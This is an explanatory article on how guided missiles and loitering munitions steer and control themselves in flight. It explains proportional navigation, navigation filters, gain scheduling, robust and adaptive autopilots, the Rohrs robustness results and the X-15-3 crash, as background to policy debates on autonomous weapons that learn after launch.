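# Fixed and adaptive behaviour in autonomous weapons during flight

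## What can change in a guided weapon after launch?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without a human doing so. Some are missiles, and others are loitering munitions, which are expendable armed aircraft that can wait over an area before attacking. They steer with much the same equipment as other guided weapons. In flight they react to their surroundings many times a second, but engineers usually set the rules for those reactions before launch. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and some proposals would treat weapons that learn after activation differently from those that do not. Judging such proposals requires knowing which parts of a weapon change between launch and impact.

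A weapon can guide itself without being autonomous in this sense. When a pilot fires a heat-seeking missile at a particular aircraft, the pilot has chosen the target, so the US Department of Defense counts the missile as semi-autonomous (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). However, an autonomous weapon needs the same machinery to reach its target.

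### From launch to impact

If a ship fires an unguided rocket at an approaching aircraft, the rocket follows a ballistic path, and a gust of wind or a small aiming error could make it miss. A guided missile can change its path after launch. Palumbo (2010), in the *Guest Editor's Introduction* to a collection of papers from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, divides a guided missile's flight into boost, midcourse and terminal phases, though some short-range missiles home on the target from the start.

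Before launch, the ship's radar tracks the aircraft, and the weapon control system works out whether the missile can reach it and where the two should meet. During boost, the missile heads for a precalculated point. It relies on navigation, which estimates its position, speed and orientation. Gyroscopes measure how fast the body is turning and accelerometers measure the forces on it, typically about 100 times a second, and the flight computer adds up these readings to obtain velocity and position. Small errors in the readings also accumulate. Bezick, Pue and Patzelt (2010), in *Inertial Navigation for Guided Missile Systems*, put the bias of a typical tactical-grade gyroscope at 1 to 10 degrees per hour, which adds up to at most a sixth of a degree over a one-minute flight. Radar tracks of the missile, or satellite positioning, can correct much of the accumulated error.

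In midcourse, the ship keeps tracking the aircraft with its radar and sends the missile updates. Guidance is the function that determines which path or acceleration will bring the weapon to its target. At this stage it may run on the ship, which then transmits steering commands, or on the missile itself. Either way, the missile must get reasonably close to the aircraft, with enough energy left to manoeuvre and at an angle from which its seeker can find the target.

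The seeker is the onboard sensor and processing that find and follow a target. A passive seeker picks up heat or stray radio energy from the aircraft. A semi-active seeker picks up the reflection of a beam that the ship or some other platform keeps pointed at the aircraft, and an active seeker carries its own transmitter. Palumbo notes that with a semi-active seeker, the source of the beam is largely responsible for choosing the target, whereas a missile with an active seeker is self-sufficient once it has locked on. The seeker supplies the measurements in the terminal phase, which begins from tens of seconds to a few seconds before impact.

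The guidance system outputs a commanded acceleration, such as 4 g to the left, and the autopilot moves fins or other actuators to produce it. *Overview of Missile Flight Control Systems* (Jackson, 2010) describes the autopilot as "a set of equations" that takes in the commanded acceleration and the missile's measured motion and gives a fin angle. The fins rotate the body, the body's new angle to the airflow produces lift, and the lift turns the missile onto a new path. The seeker then measures the slightly changed geometry between missile and aircraft, and the loop repeats until the missile strikes the aircraft or a fuze sets off the warhead close by.

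### A changing path under a fixed rule

One of the oldest and commonest guidance rules is proportional navigation. Sailors know the principle behind it: if another vessel stays on the same bearing while the distance shrinks, the two ships will collide. For a missile the bearing is the direction of the line of sight, the straight line from missile to target. A line of sight that rotates means a miss, so the rule commands a sideways acceleration in proportion to the rotation:

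acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

The designers choose the constant N. With N = 4, a closing speed of 1,000 m/s and a rotation rate of 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) per second, the commanded acceleration is 40 m/s², or about 4 g.

Suppose the aircraft is 10 km away at that moment, with ten seconds remaining. If the missile flew straight on, it would pass about a kilometre from the aircraft. If it follows the command and responds instantly, and the aircraft holds its course, the rotation rate falls with the square of the time remaining. The command drops to 10 m/s² with five seconds left and to 2.5 m/s² with two and a half seconds left. If the aircraft then turned sharply, the line of sight would rotate faster again and the command would increase. The flight computer performs the same multiplication throughout, with the same N, although someone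 watching would see a hard turn, a gentle curve and another hard turn, and might well call the missile adaptive.

The constant has a lower bound, which Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*, derive from the geometry. Write R for the range, V for the closing speed and ω for the rotation rate. Perpendicular to the line of sight,

R × (rate of change of ω) = 2Vω + target's acceleration − missile's acceleration

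Without steering, the term 2Vω makes the rotation grow as the range closes. If the missile follows the rule and accelerates at NVω, the remaining terms are −(N − 2)Vω and the target's acceleration. The rotation then shrinks if N is above 2 and grows if N is below 2.

Because each command starts from a fresh measurement, errors need not accumulate. Homing can tolerate, up to a point, imprecise sensors, unexpected manoeuvres by the target and a missile that responds more slowly than the design assumed, all of which Palumbo and colleagues mention. Beyond that point the limits are mostly physical, because the guidance rule cannot make a missile manoeuvre harder than its airframe allows. Jackson cites a common rule of thumb that a missile needs three times the target's acceleration, so one meant for targets pulling 10 g must itself sustain 30 g.

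### Where a navigation filter fits

Sensor readings are noisy, and some of the quantities that guidance needs, such as the target's own acceleration, are not among the readings at all. A filter estimates them. One filter usually follows the motion of the target and another, the navigation filter, corrects the missile's knowledge of its own position and orientation. Both are commonly Kalman filters, which work in two steps. The filter first uses a model of motion to predict the present situation, then compares the prediction with a new measurement and moves part of the way towards it:

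new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − predicted measurement)

If the missile's predicted position is 100 m east of a reference point, its measured position is 110 m east and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 103 m east. K is larger the more reliable the measurement is compared with the prediction.

A navigation filter updates its estimate of where the missile is on every cycle. This is not learning, because the model of motion and the assumed amount of noise ordinarily stay as the designers wrote them. In the basic, linear form of the filter, even the successive values of K follow from those assumptions, regardless of what the sensors measure. *Guidance Filter Fundamentals* (Palumbo, Harrison and colleagues, 2010) contrasts this with the extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear relations by approximating them anew around each estimate. Its values of K depend on the measurements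 in that engagement, and a wrong model or a run of poor measurements can make its estimates diverge rapidly from the truth. The rule for computing K still stays the same from launch to impact, so a navigation filter belongs with feedback by a fixed rule.

Some changes are hard to classify. The noise in a radar measurement may change during an engagement, and Palumbo and colleagues consider it more effective to estimate the noise in real time than to fix a value beforehand. A filter that does this revises a number that controls how strongly it responds to the next measurement, which looks much more like a weapon changing its own settings. The navigation filter that Bezick and colleagues describe also estimates the errors of the missile's instruments in flight and corrects later readings for them. Here the revised number describes an instrument such as a gyroscope, so it seems fair to treat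 it as another estimate, but an engineer could reasonably classify it differently.

### Six levels of change

The word "adaptive" covers all of this and much more, so it helps to say exactly what changes. In the table, a gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller responds to an error (N acts as a gain in proportional navigation). Mission parameters are the limits set for a mission, such as target types, area, duration and number of engagements.

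| Level | What changes in flight | What stays as it was at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Preset path | Fin or thrust movements that hold the weapon on course | The course and the destination |
| Feedback by a fixed rule | The path, as measurements come in | The rule and its constants |
| Settings read from a table | The gains, according to conditions such as speed and altitude | The table |
| Settings changed by an update rule | The gains, according to how the weapon has actually been flying | The update rule |
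| Learned parameters changed in flight | How the weapon recognises targets or chooses between actions | The learning procedure |
| Mission parameters changed | What the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how often | The guidance, autopilot and recognition software |

Engineers call the third level gain scheduling and the fourth adaptive control. Both concern how the weapon flies. A change at the fifth level can alter what the weapon classifies as a target, and a change at the sixth alters the limits that a human set. The rows are not ordered by danger. Changing a single number in the mission parameters can double the area in which a weapon is allowed to attack, whereas a mathematically complex update rule for fin gains may not affect the choice of target.

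A weapon may also be open at one level and closed at another. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, flew towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it began a radar search of the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. Its path depended on what the radar detected, but it searched in a pattern chosen in advance. More generally, Work writes that US autonomous weapons compare what their sensors detect with a library of approved targets and attack only those targets, within a limited search area and time. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that humans also set the loitering time, area and category of target beforehand for loitering weapons that could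 acquire and engage targets autonomously.

### When the change happens and who makes it

For weapons that recognise targets with a trained model, the timing of a change matters as much as its level. A loitering munition, for example, might use a model to identify armoured vehicles in camera images. Before deployment, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the model can distinguish armoured vehicles from lorries well enough in tests. If the parameters then stay fixed while the weapon is in use, the model is frozen. A frozen model still produces different outputs for different images, just as proportional navigation produces different commands for different geometries.

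Engineers may update the model between missions by retraining it on recordings from earlier ones, testing the result and loading it into the next batch of munitions. Each munition still flies with a model that was finished before launch. A loitering munition normally destroys itself when it attacks, so its recordings can help later munitions only if it transmits them first.

An operator might use a datalink to send the weapon a new target position, which changes the data that guidance uses, or to shift its search area, which changes a mission parameter. Neither order changes the recognition model, and a person makes the decision in both cases. A weapon that extended its own search area would change that same parameter without a person deciding.

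Online learning, which legal writers also call in situ learning, means changing a model's learned parameters during a mission. If the munition adjusted its recognition model using the vehicles it had just filmed, it would attack with a version created after launch that nobody had tested. None of the other arrangements allows this, as long as engineers test each new version before loading it.

Designers normally fix the limits on a weapon's mission at launch, but a weapon meant to hit a moving target must keep responding to feedback in flight. Palumbo describes every fielded missile guidance and control system as a feedback system. The United States developed and successfully tested the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could fly out as far as 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. According to Work, defence leaders declined to field it because they thought the risk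 of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. A datalink would have let an operator intervene, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack. This case suggests that preset limits may not provide enough reassurance when they are wide, and it offers little support for letting a weapon widen them itself.

Learned parameters cause problems earlier, in testing. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen described machine learning in weapons as still experimental because of basic problems with predictability. They concluded that systems able to adapt or learn would need new verification methods. Control gains are harder to classify. A missile responds to its fins very differently at different speeds and altitudes, so one set of gains often will not work for a whole flight. Designers have to decide whether to calculate other sets before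 launch or let the autopilot find them in flight.

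## How does a fixed autopilot cope with changing flight conditions?

The fin angle that produces a commanded acceleration depends on how hard the air pushes on the fins. That force is roughly proportional to dynamic pressure:

dynamic pressure = ½ × air density × speed²

At an altitude of 10 km, a missile flying at 310 m/s experiences a dynamic pressure of about 20 kilopascals (kPa). Doubling its speed to 620 m/s raises the pressure to about 80 kPa, so the same fin deflection produces roughly four times the force. If the autopilot's gains are set for the lower speed, every correction at the higher speed is about four times too strong, so the missile overshoots, corrects back too hard and may oscillate out of control. Gains set for the higher speed make the missile sluggish at the lower speed.

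Burning fuel also makes the missile lighter and moves its centre of mass. If the aerodynamic force acts behind the centre of mass, the airflow pushes the nose back into line, as with a weathervane. If it acts ahead of the centre of mass, the airflow pushes the nose further out of line, and the autopilot has to keep correcting it. The same missile can switch between the two as its angle to the airflow changes. In their presentation *Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles*, Fisher and Ridgely (2020), two engineers at the missile manufacturer Raytheon, add that some missiles go from subsonic to supersonic flight within seconds, and that the turning effect of the fins can change by more than 100% in a short time. They consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to find a single controller that performs well over the whole flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the missile has to fly.

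Engineers faced this problem as early as the Talos, a US Navy ramjet missile that flew at speeds from low subsonic to more than twice the speed of sound, and at altitudes from sea level to above 70,000 feet. Paddison's *The Talos Control System* describes a timer that cut the autopilot's gain by a factor of 2.6 at 1.75 seconds after launch, because the control surfaces became more effective as the missile accelerated. After the booster separated, pressure switches set the gain according to altitude. The gain needed no correction for speed because the engine's fuel control regulated the Mach number (speed as a multiple of the speed of sound). The Talos adjusted its gain according to its own performance only in the last seconds of flight.

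### The three-loop autopilot

According to Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, most interceptors with cross-shaped fins now in service use a three-loop autopilot to control pitch and yaw. These missiles can turn in any direction without banking first.

Suppose guidance commands 10 g upwards and the accelerometer measures 6 g. The outer loop multiplies the difference by a gain to get the rate at which the nose should rotate. The middle loop subtracts the rotation rate measured by the gyroscope, multiplies the remainder by another gain and adds up the result over time, so even a small persistent error keeps moving the fins until it disappears. The inner loop subtracts the measured rotation rate again, which damps fast swings as a shock absorber does, and multiplies by a third gain to get the fin angle. A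 further constant scales the incoming command so that the missile settles at the commanded acceleration.

Jackson works through an example for a missile at Mach 3, with its body at 10 degrees to the airflow. The three gains are 4.5, 14.3 and −0.37, and the scaling constant is 1.1. After a sudden command, the missile first accelerates slightly the wrong way, because the tail has to push down to bring the nose up. It reaches about 63% of the commanded acceleration within 0.18 seconds of the command and later overshoots by a few per cent.

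### Stability margins

An autopilot's corrections arrive late because the sensors, the computer and the fin actuators all add delay, and the body takes time to rotate. A short delay hardly matters if the missile wobbles slowly, but at some faster rate the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the missile the way it is already swinging. The wobble dies out if the loop gain (the size of the returning correction relative to the disturbance that caused it) is below one at that rate. If the gain is above one, the wobble grows and the loop is unstable.

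The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers usually express it in decibels, and 6 dB is a factor of two. With an unstable airframe, the gain also has a lower limit, because corrections that are too weak can't stop the nose from swinging away. The phase margin is the extra delay the loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. A phase margin of 30 degrees is a twelfth of a cycle, or about 28 milliseconds for a wobble of three cycles per second.

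Jackson gives a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 30 degrees as common requirements. His example has margins of 12.3 dB and 44 degrees, so its loop gain could roughly quadruple before the system became unstable. He warns, however, that the example omits sensor behaviour and computing delays, which might lower both margins considerably. In the presentation *Control of Flight*, Lavretsky (2026), a senior Boeing engineer, calls robustness and margins the only features of any control design that are "guaranteed to be safe".

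### Gain scheduling

To build the table of gains that the autopilot will read in flight, engineers start with a grid of flight conditions, for example a range of Mach numbers at each of several altitudes. At each grid point, they calculate a steady flight state and replace the full equations of motion with linear ones that hold for small departures from that state. They then choose gains that make the linear model respond quickly, with little overshoot and adequate stability margins, and store those gains in the table.

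The size of the table depends mostly on how many conditions it covers. *Modeling a Classical Three-Loop Autopilot*, a worked example for the Aerospace Blockset simulation package, uses two, the Mach number and the body's angle to the airflow. Gaudet lists four as typical: Mach number, altitude, and the angles to the airflow in pitch and yaw. Ten values of each of these four would give 10,000 combinations. Jackson writes that engineers might have to repeat the design steps for thousands of operating conditions.

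In flight, the computer estimates the current conditions, finds the nearest entries in its table of gains and interpolates between them. The estimates can be wrong. Fisher and Ridgely note that most missiles have no room or budget for sensors that measure the surrounding air, so they usually rely on navigation for their speed, which is measured relative to the ground. If navigation gives 500 m/s with a 30 m/s tailwind, the true dynamic pressure is about 12% lower than the computer assumes, and the table returns a gain meant for slightly different conditions.

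Interpolation adds an error of its own. Take an idealised missile whose fins become more effective in exact proportion to dynamic pressure, so that the ideal gain is 40 divided by the dynamic pressure in kPa. The engineers store a gain of 2.0 at 20 kPa and 0.5 at 80 kPa. At 50 kPa, halfway between, the autopilot interpolates to 1.25, but the ideal gain is 0.8. The loop gain is therefore 56% too high, or 3.9 dB. If the design has a gain margin of 6 dB at each stored point, the missile remains stable, although it has used up nearly two thirds of the margin in decibels. Adding a third entry of 1.0 at 40 kPa removes most of the error:

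| Dynamic pressure | Ideal gain | Gain from two entries | Gain from three entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kPa | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 kPa | 1.33 | 1.75 (31% too high) | 1.5 (12.5% too high) |
| 40 kPa | 1.0 | 1.5 (50% too high) | 1.0 |
| 50 kPa | 0.8 | 1.25 (56% too high) | 0.875 (9% too high) |
| 60 kPa | 0.67 | 1.0 (50% too high) | 0.75 (12.5% too high) |
| 80 kPa | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With three entries, the loop gain is never more than 12.5% (about 1 dB) too high. This limit depends on where the new entry goes. If the engineers had placed it at 50 kPa, where the error was largest, the loop gain would still be 22.5% too high at 35 kPa.

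The margin must also cover other errors. If the fins are 30% more effective than the wind-tunnel data indicated, the loop gain at 50 kPa with two entries is 1.56 × 1.3, or about 2.03, times its intended value. This is just past the 6 dB limit, so the missile becomes unstable. With three entries, the factor at 50 kPa is about 1.4. In this idealised case, the computer could divide 40 by the dynamic pressure instead of using a table, but real aerodynamics rarely follow such a simple formula.

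Engineers check the design between the stored points as well as at them. *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* (2026) describes a controller for landing a rocket under power, with gains scheduled by airspeed. The paper reports that one margin fell slightly below 6 dB between design points, and that the designers accepted this rather than add another point. Their controller needed six points, whereas an earlier version with the same structure had used more than twenty.

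Because the gain table is finished before launch, an engineer can look up in advance which gain the autopilot will use at any speed and altitude.

### Robust control

A gain margin covers an error in a single quantity at a single place in the loop, but in a real missile several quantities are wrong together. In robust control, the designer specifies in advance how large the errors may be, then looks for one set of gains, or one fixed control law, that keeps the missile stable for every combination of errors within those limits. The controller does not detect the errors or change its settings in response.

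Jackson describes a way to measure how much modelling error an autopilot can tolerate. On a graph, one axis shows the error in how strongly the airflow turns the missile's nose, and the other shows the error in how strongly the fins turn it. The origin represents a perfect model, and the missile is unstable beyond a boundary some distance away. The shortest distance from the origin to that boundary is the smallest combined error that could cause a loss of control. A computer can search for the nearest point on the boundary, and the method extends to more than two errors.

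Other methods build the tolerance into the design. In H-infinity design, engineers look for the controller that minimises the largest amplification, at any frequency, from inputs such as steering commands to unwanted outputs such as tracking errors. Jackson reports that this worked well for missile autopilots at individual flight conditions, but the controllers were complex, hard to implement and not easy to design automatically for the whole flight envelope. In the 1990s, his laboratory tried a related method that engineers could automate, but the programme stopped before they could show that the resulting autopilot would run in real time.

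Engineers can combine robust control with gain scheduling by designing a robust controller at each point in the table. The rocket designers did something like this at their first design point. They required adequate margins for models built from the extreme values of all the uncertain quantities, because they found that stability across all combinations of those quantities depended on it. A robust controller's guarantee covers only the errors its designers included, up to the stated size.

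### What fixed designs cost

*Robust Sliding Mode Control for Air-to-Air Missile* (2024) calls gain scheduling the most common form of missile control, but says it requires very accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics at each design point, which is not always possible to get because supersonic testing is expensive. Lavretsky, who has developed adaptive controllers at Boeing, argues for making designs less dependent on accurate models instead of doing more wind-tunnel testing.

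The table also takes work to design and maintain. *Design of a Missile Autopilot using Adaptive Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion* (Hindman, 2005), another Raytheon paper, describes a choice between a dense table, which uses a lot of onboard memory, and large margins, which may limit how aggressively the missile can manoeuvre. Memory is probably a smaller concern now than in 2005, but modifying a missile during its service life still often means redesigning the table, and a missile that carries different payloads on different flights would need a design for each.

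Hindman also raises a more basic difficulty, which is that gain scheduling relies on conditions changing slowly. The engineers calculate margins at each point as if the missile stayed there. Under high thrust or at large angles to the airflow, conditions change fast, and the stability calculated at each point may not carry over to the whole flight. The angle to the airflow is particularly awkward to schedule on because the autopilot itself changes it with every manoeuvre.

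Simulations give some idea of how much these weaknesses matter. At Mach 2 and 20,000 feet, Hindman found that a conventional gain-scheduled autopilot responded to a 7 g command about as quickly as his adaptive design, with time constants of around 0.16 seconds. Gaudet likewise found little difference under ideal conditions between a gain-scheduled autopilot and controllers trained by machine learning, but the gain-scheduled autopilot intercepted fewer targets when the aerodynamics differed from the model or the target manoeuvred. His gain table had only three design points, so adding more might have narrowed the gap.

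Dorsey, Oveissi and colleagues tested a three-loop autopilot with a single set of gains instead of a table of them in *Swarm-optimized Adaptive Augmentation of Missile Autopilot* (2025). It did about as well as an adaptive version in a simulated interception that began at Mach 0.5, which suggests that one set can sometimes be enough for a whole engagement. Its performance fell substantially when they multiplied some aerodynamic coefficients by factors from 0.2 to 2. A well-tested missile should not differ that much from its model, so the result is more informative about extreme modelling errors than ordinary ones.

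Fisher and Ridgely write that manufacturers need missiles with very high performance and reliability at the lowest possible cost. Because each missile flies only once, it cannot have the best components or backup subsystems, and manufacturers also want to spend less on testing before production. The designers usually know the mass well, but they are less sure of the air density, the forces on the body, the effectiveness of the fins and the centre of pressure (the point where the aerodynamic force acts). Wind-tunnel measurements contain errors, and the missile may bend in flight or differ from the model tested.

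Fisher and Ridgely ask whether a more robust fixed controller could cope with changing flight conditions. It may at low dynamic pressure, where an ordinary design can already have enough margin. At high dynamic pressure, actuator speed, the filters that suppress body vibration and computer delays all limit how much error any design can tolerate. To illustrate this, they designed two controllers for the same missile. One responded quickly but became unstable when the centre of pressure moved by a specified amount. The other stayed stable after the same shift but responded much more slowly, which reduces accuracy in the final moments, when the missile has to correct its course at short notice.

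In a more detailed simulation of a high-speed missile, the model's errors varied at random from run to run, and the missile received repeated commands to manoeuvre in pitch and yaw. The fixed controller lost stability in some runs at high dynamic pressure, while an adaptive controller stayed stable in all of them.

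## What happens when an autopilot tunes itself in flight?

A gain-scheduled autopilot uses the gains in its table whether or not the missile is responding as it should. If the fins are only half as effective as the wind-tunnel data indicated, the missile stays sluggish for the rest of the flight. An adaptive autopilot measures the missile's response and uses an update rule to change the gains during flight. The Talos did this in its last seconds, and so did the adaptive controller in Fisher and Ridgely's simulation.

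### Following a reference model

In model reference adaptive control, the designers write equations, called the reference model, for how they want the missile to respond to a command. In flight, the computer feeds each command to both the reference model and the real autopilot, and subtracts the model's response from the missile's. An update rule then changes the autopilot's gains in the direction that should make the difference smaller.

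Take a missile rolling about its long axis. The designers want its roll rate to follow this reference model:

rate of change of desired roll rate = 2 × (command − desired roll rate)

After a new command, the desired roll rate covers about 63% of the gap in half a second. The real missile obeys

rate of change of roll rate = b × fin angle − 2 × roll rate

where b is the effectiveness of the fins, and the autopilot sets the fin angle to k × command. If b is 2, a gain of k = 1 makes the missile behave exactly like the model. If b is really 1, the missile reaches only half the commanded roll rate, and the correct gain is 2.

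The autopilot can find this gain without knowing b. Write e for the error, the actual roll rate minus the desired one. The update rule is

rate of change of k = −γ × e × command

The designers choose γ, the adaptation rate. When the missile responds too weakly to a positive command, e is negative and k rises. When e is zero, k does not change.

To prove that this arrangement is stable, engineers combine the error in the response and the error in the gain into one quantity:

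V = e² + (b/γ) × (k − correct gain)²

From the equations above, the rate of change of V is −4e². V therefore cannot grow, so both errors stay bounded and the missile's response approaches that of the reference model. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function, and many modern adaptive controllers rely on this type of proof. The proof does not guarantee that k reaches the correct value, because V stops falling once e is zero.

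### What an autopilot can learn in a short flight

If the command is zero, neither the missile nor the model rolls. The error stays at zero and k keeps whatever value it had, right or wrong. A small command produces a small error and a slow correction. In the example, suppose that γ is 0.01, that k starts at 1 and that the correct gain is 2:

| Constant roll command | Time to remove 90% of the error in the gain |
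|---|---|
| 10 degrees per second | 4 seconds |
| 5 degrees per second | 18 seconds |
| 2.5 degrees per second | 73 seconds |
| 1 degree per second | 460 seconds |

For small commands, the speed of learning is roughly proportional to the square of the command, because the command produces the error and the update rule then multiplies the error by the command. The designers could raise γ a hundredfold so that the autopilot learns quickly from a command of 1 degree per second. But if a command of 10 degrees per second then arrived while k was still 1, k would jump to about 2.7, drop back to about 1.5 and keep swinging about 1.6 times a second for several seconds.

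A real missile has more than one unknown. Suppose the designers are also unsure how strongly the air damps the roll, so they give the autopilot another adjustable gain, which multiplies the measured roll rate. During a steady roll, an error in one gain can cancel an error in the other, so the missile can hold exactly the commanded rate even though both gains are wrong. Separating the two errors requires a command that varies in enough different ways, a condition engineers call persistent excitation.

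An interception gives a self-tuning autopilot little information to learn from. The terminal phase is short, and on a good collision course the guidance commands shrink. In the earlier example of proportional navigation, they fell sixteenfold in seven and a half seconds, which would slow the learning of a gain by a factor of roughly 250. If the target then turned sharply, the autopilot would need good gains at once. Designers could make the missile weave to gather information, but this would slow it and might disturb the seeker.

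A missile can often follow its reference model closely even if its autopilot has not learned the right gains, as long as its manoeuvres stay similar. The wrong gains become a problem when the missile has to manoeuvre differently.

### Parameter drift

The stability proof assumed that the fins respond instantly and the sensors are exact. Without those assumptions, an adaptive autopilot can lose control of a missile that was flying well. Suppose a simple autopilot steers a missile's heading:

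rate of change of heading = gain × (commanded heading − heading)

In this ideal form, any positive gain is stable, and a higher gain only brings the missile round faster. A designer might therefore let the gain grow whenever there is an error:

rate of change of gain = 10 × (measured error)²

The real missile, however, has two lags of 0.1 seconds between the command and the turn, for example in the fin actuator and the rotation of the body. If the heading wobbles at 10 radians per second (1.6 cycles per second), each lag delays the correction by an eighth of a cycle. The step from turn rate to heading adds another quarter of a cycle, so the correction arrives half a cycle late. The loop gain at that frequency is the autopilot's gain divided by 20, so the missile is stable only for gains below 20. A starting gain of 10 leaves the customary margin of 6 dB.

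If the missile flies perfectly straight but its heading sensor has noise with a root-mean-square value (a typical size) of 0.1 degrees, the squared error averages 0.01 and the gain rises by about 0.1 a second. The gain goes from 10 to 20 in about 100 seconds, although nothing needed correcting. The true time would be somewhat shorter, because the noise also shakes the missile more as the margin shrinks. Past 20, the growing oscillation increases the squared error, which makes the gain climb even faster. The rule can never lower the gain, because a square is never negative.

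This slow wandering of an adaptive gain is called parameter drift. A short flight gives some protection. In the example, the gain is about 12 and the margin 4.4 dB after 20 seconds, but after a minute the gain is about 16 and the margin 1.9 dB. The drift grows with the square of the noise, however, so with noise of 0.3 degrees the gain would reach the limit in about 11 seconds.

### The Rohrs results

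In the 1970s, many theorists hoped that a stability proof would settle the matter. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues, 2010) reports that Egardt pointed out in 1978 that conventional model reference adaptive controllers lacked robustness, and that Rohrs and colleagues analysed the problem in detail in the early 1980s.

Rohrs and colleagues took a stable system about as simple as the rolling missile and added two seemingly harmless, heavily damped lags that the designer's model had left out. The adaptive system could then become unstable in two situations. The first was a command that oscillated at the frequency where the response arrives half a cycle late. The response then has the opposite sign to the one assumed in the update rule, so the rule can push the gains the wrong way. The second was a disturbance in the measured output, at any frequency.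 The heading example is a simplified version of this second case, with sensor noise as the disturbance.

According to Xargay and colleagues, the results set off an "ideological controversy" among control theorists. Georgiou and colleagues later proved more generally that a conventional adaptive controller has no robustness margin under one standard measure of the distance between a model and the real system, so even an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the controller unstable. Other researchers found controllers that were stable in the long run but followed commands very badly before they settled. This matters particularly for a missile, whose flight may end before the gains settle.

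An adaptive controller may still work on a real missile, but these findings mean that a proof for the simplified equations gives little assurance that it will, because a real missile has actuators, vibration and noise. A fixed autopilot also has unmodelled lags, but its gains don't change, so engineers can measure its stability margins and expect them to hold for the next flight in the same conditions.

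### The X-15-3 accident

An adaptive controller had already played a part in the fatal crash of an X-15, a crewed rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. The aircraft that crashed, X-15-3, was the only one of the three X-15s that had the controller, Honeywell's MH-96.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 autopilot tuned itself. The autopilot raised each gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep this self-sustaining oscillation, called a limit cycle, below a preset size. It also contained reference models for pitch and roll, with time constants of a half and a third of a second, but it didn't use the difference between model and aircraft to set its gains. The high gain made the aircraft follow the reference models closely at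 any speed or altitude, without a table of gains or measurements of the surrounding air. To achieve this, the designers gave up most of the gain margin that a fixed autopilot would keep.

The arrangement worked well for years. NASA used it on 65 flights, at altitudes up to 354,200 feet and at dynamic pressures from almost nothing to about 90 kPa. The aircraft responded in nearly the same way in essentially all aerodynamic conditions, and the designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains. The flights also revealed two faults. Pilot commands and stray signals could reduce the gain at bad moments, and sometimes the gain rose above the critical value. Mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation could then turn the oscillation into growing motions of the whole aircraft. Saturation probably mattered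 because a signal at its limit can't grow, so its size no longer indicates how far the gain exceeds the critical value.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams made his seventh flight in the X-15 programme, flying X-15-3. NASA's biography of Adams, *Michael J. Adams*, describes the flight. During the climb, at about 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance distracted him and slightly degraded control. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre became excessive, and the nose began to drift off course. It was 15 degrees off at the peak of 266,000 feet, and soon the aircraft was descending with its nose at right angles to the flight path. It then entered a spin at Mach 5.

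The aircraft recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive, with a good chance of rolling upright and landing. At that moment the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, which stopped its gain changer from reducing the pitch gain as the rising dynamic pressure required. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently, exceeded 15 g and broke up at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

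#### The official findings

The Air Force and NASA accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift off course because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo. The electrical disturbance had made the control system less effective and added to his workload. According to NASA's summary of the findings, the MH-96 adaptive controller then caused the aircraft to break up. The board's two major recommendations were to show the aircraft's heading in the control room and to screen pilots for susceptibility to vertigo, and neither concerned the adaptive controller.

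#### Later analyses

Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined the controller's part more closely in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the control surface on one wing. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, paused at about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, with a limit cycle in the adaptive gains. On their account, the loss of effectiveness changed the aircraft too much for even the adaptive MH-96 to find adequate gains.

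The match is suggestive, but the 80% loss is an assumption. Dydek and colleagues say only that the disturbance could have caused such a change, and they had no recorded data from the crash. Their simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing-rocking and the recovery from the spin. The missing recovery is a problem for an account of the controller's role, because the limit cycle that destroyed the real aircraft came after it. In their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they are more cautious and ask how events "might have led" to the crash.

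NASA returned to the accident in 2014, partly because it planned to use adaptive control on a new rocket. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only accident so far to kill crew aboard an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, give more weight than the board did to the electrical, control and instrument failures behind the pilot's decisions. NASA (2015) traces the disturbance to a motor in an experiment on the wing. The motor had flown safely at lower altitudes but produced electrical arcs in the thin air higher up. One of Adams's main instruments had a special mode for the experiments but did not show which mode it was in. Engineers had considered the limit cycle harmless on its own.

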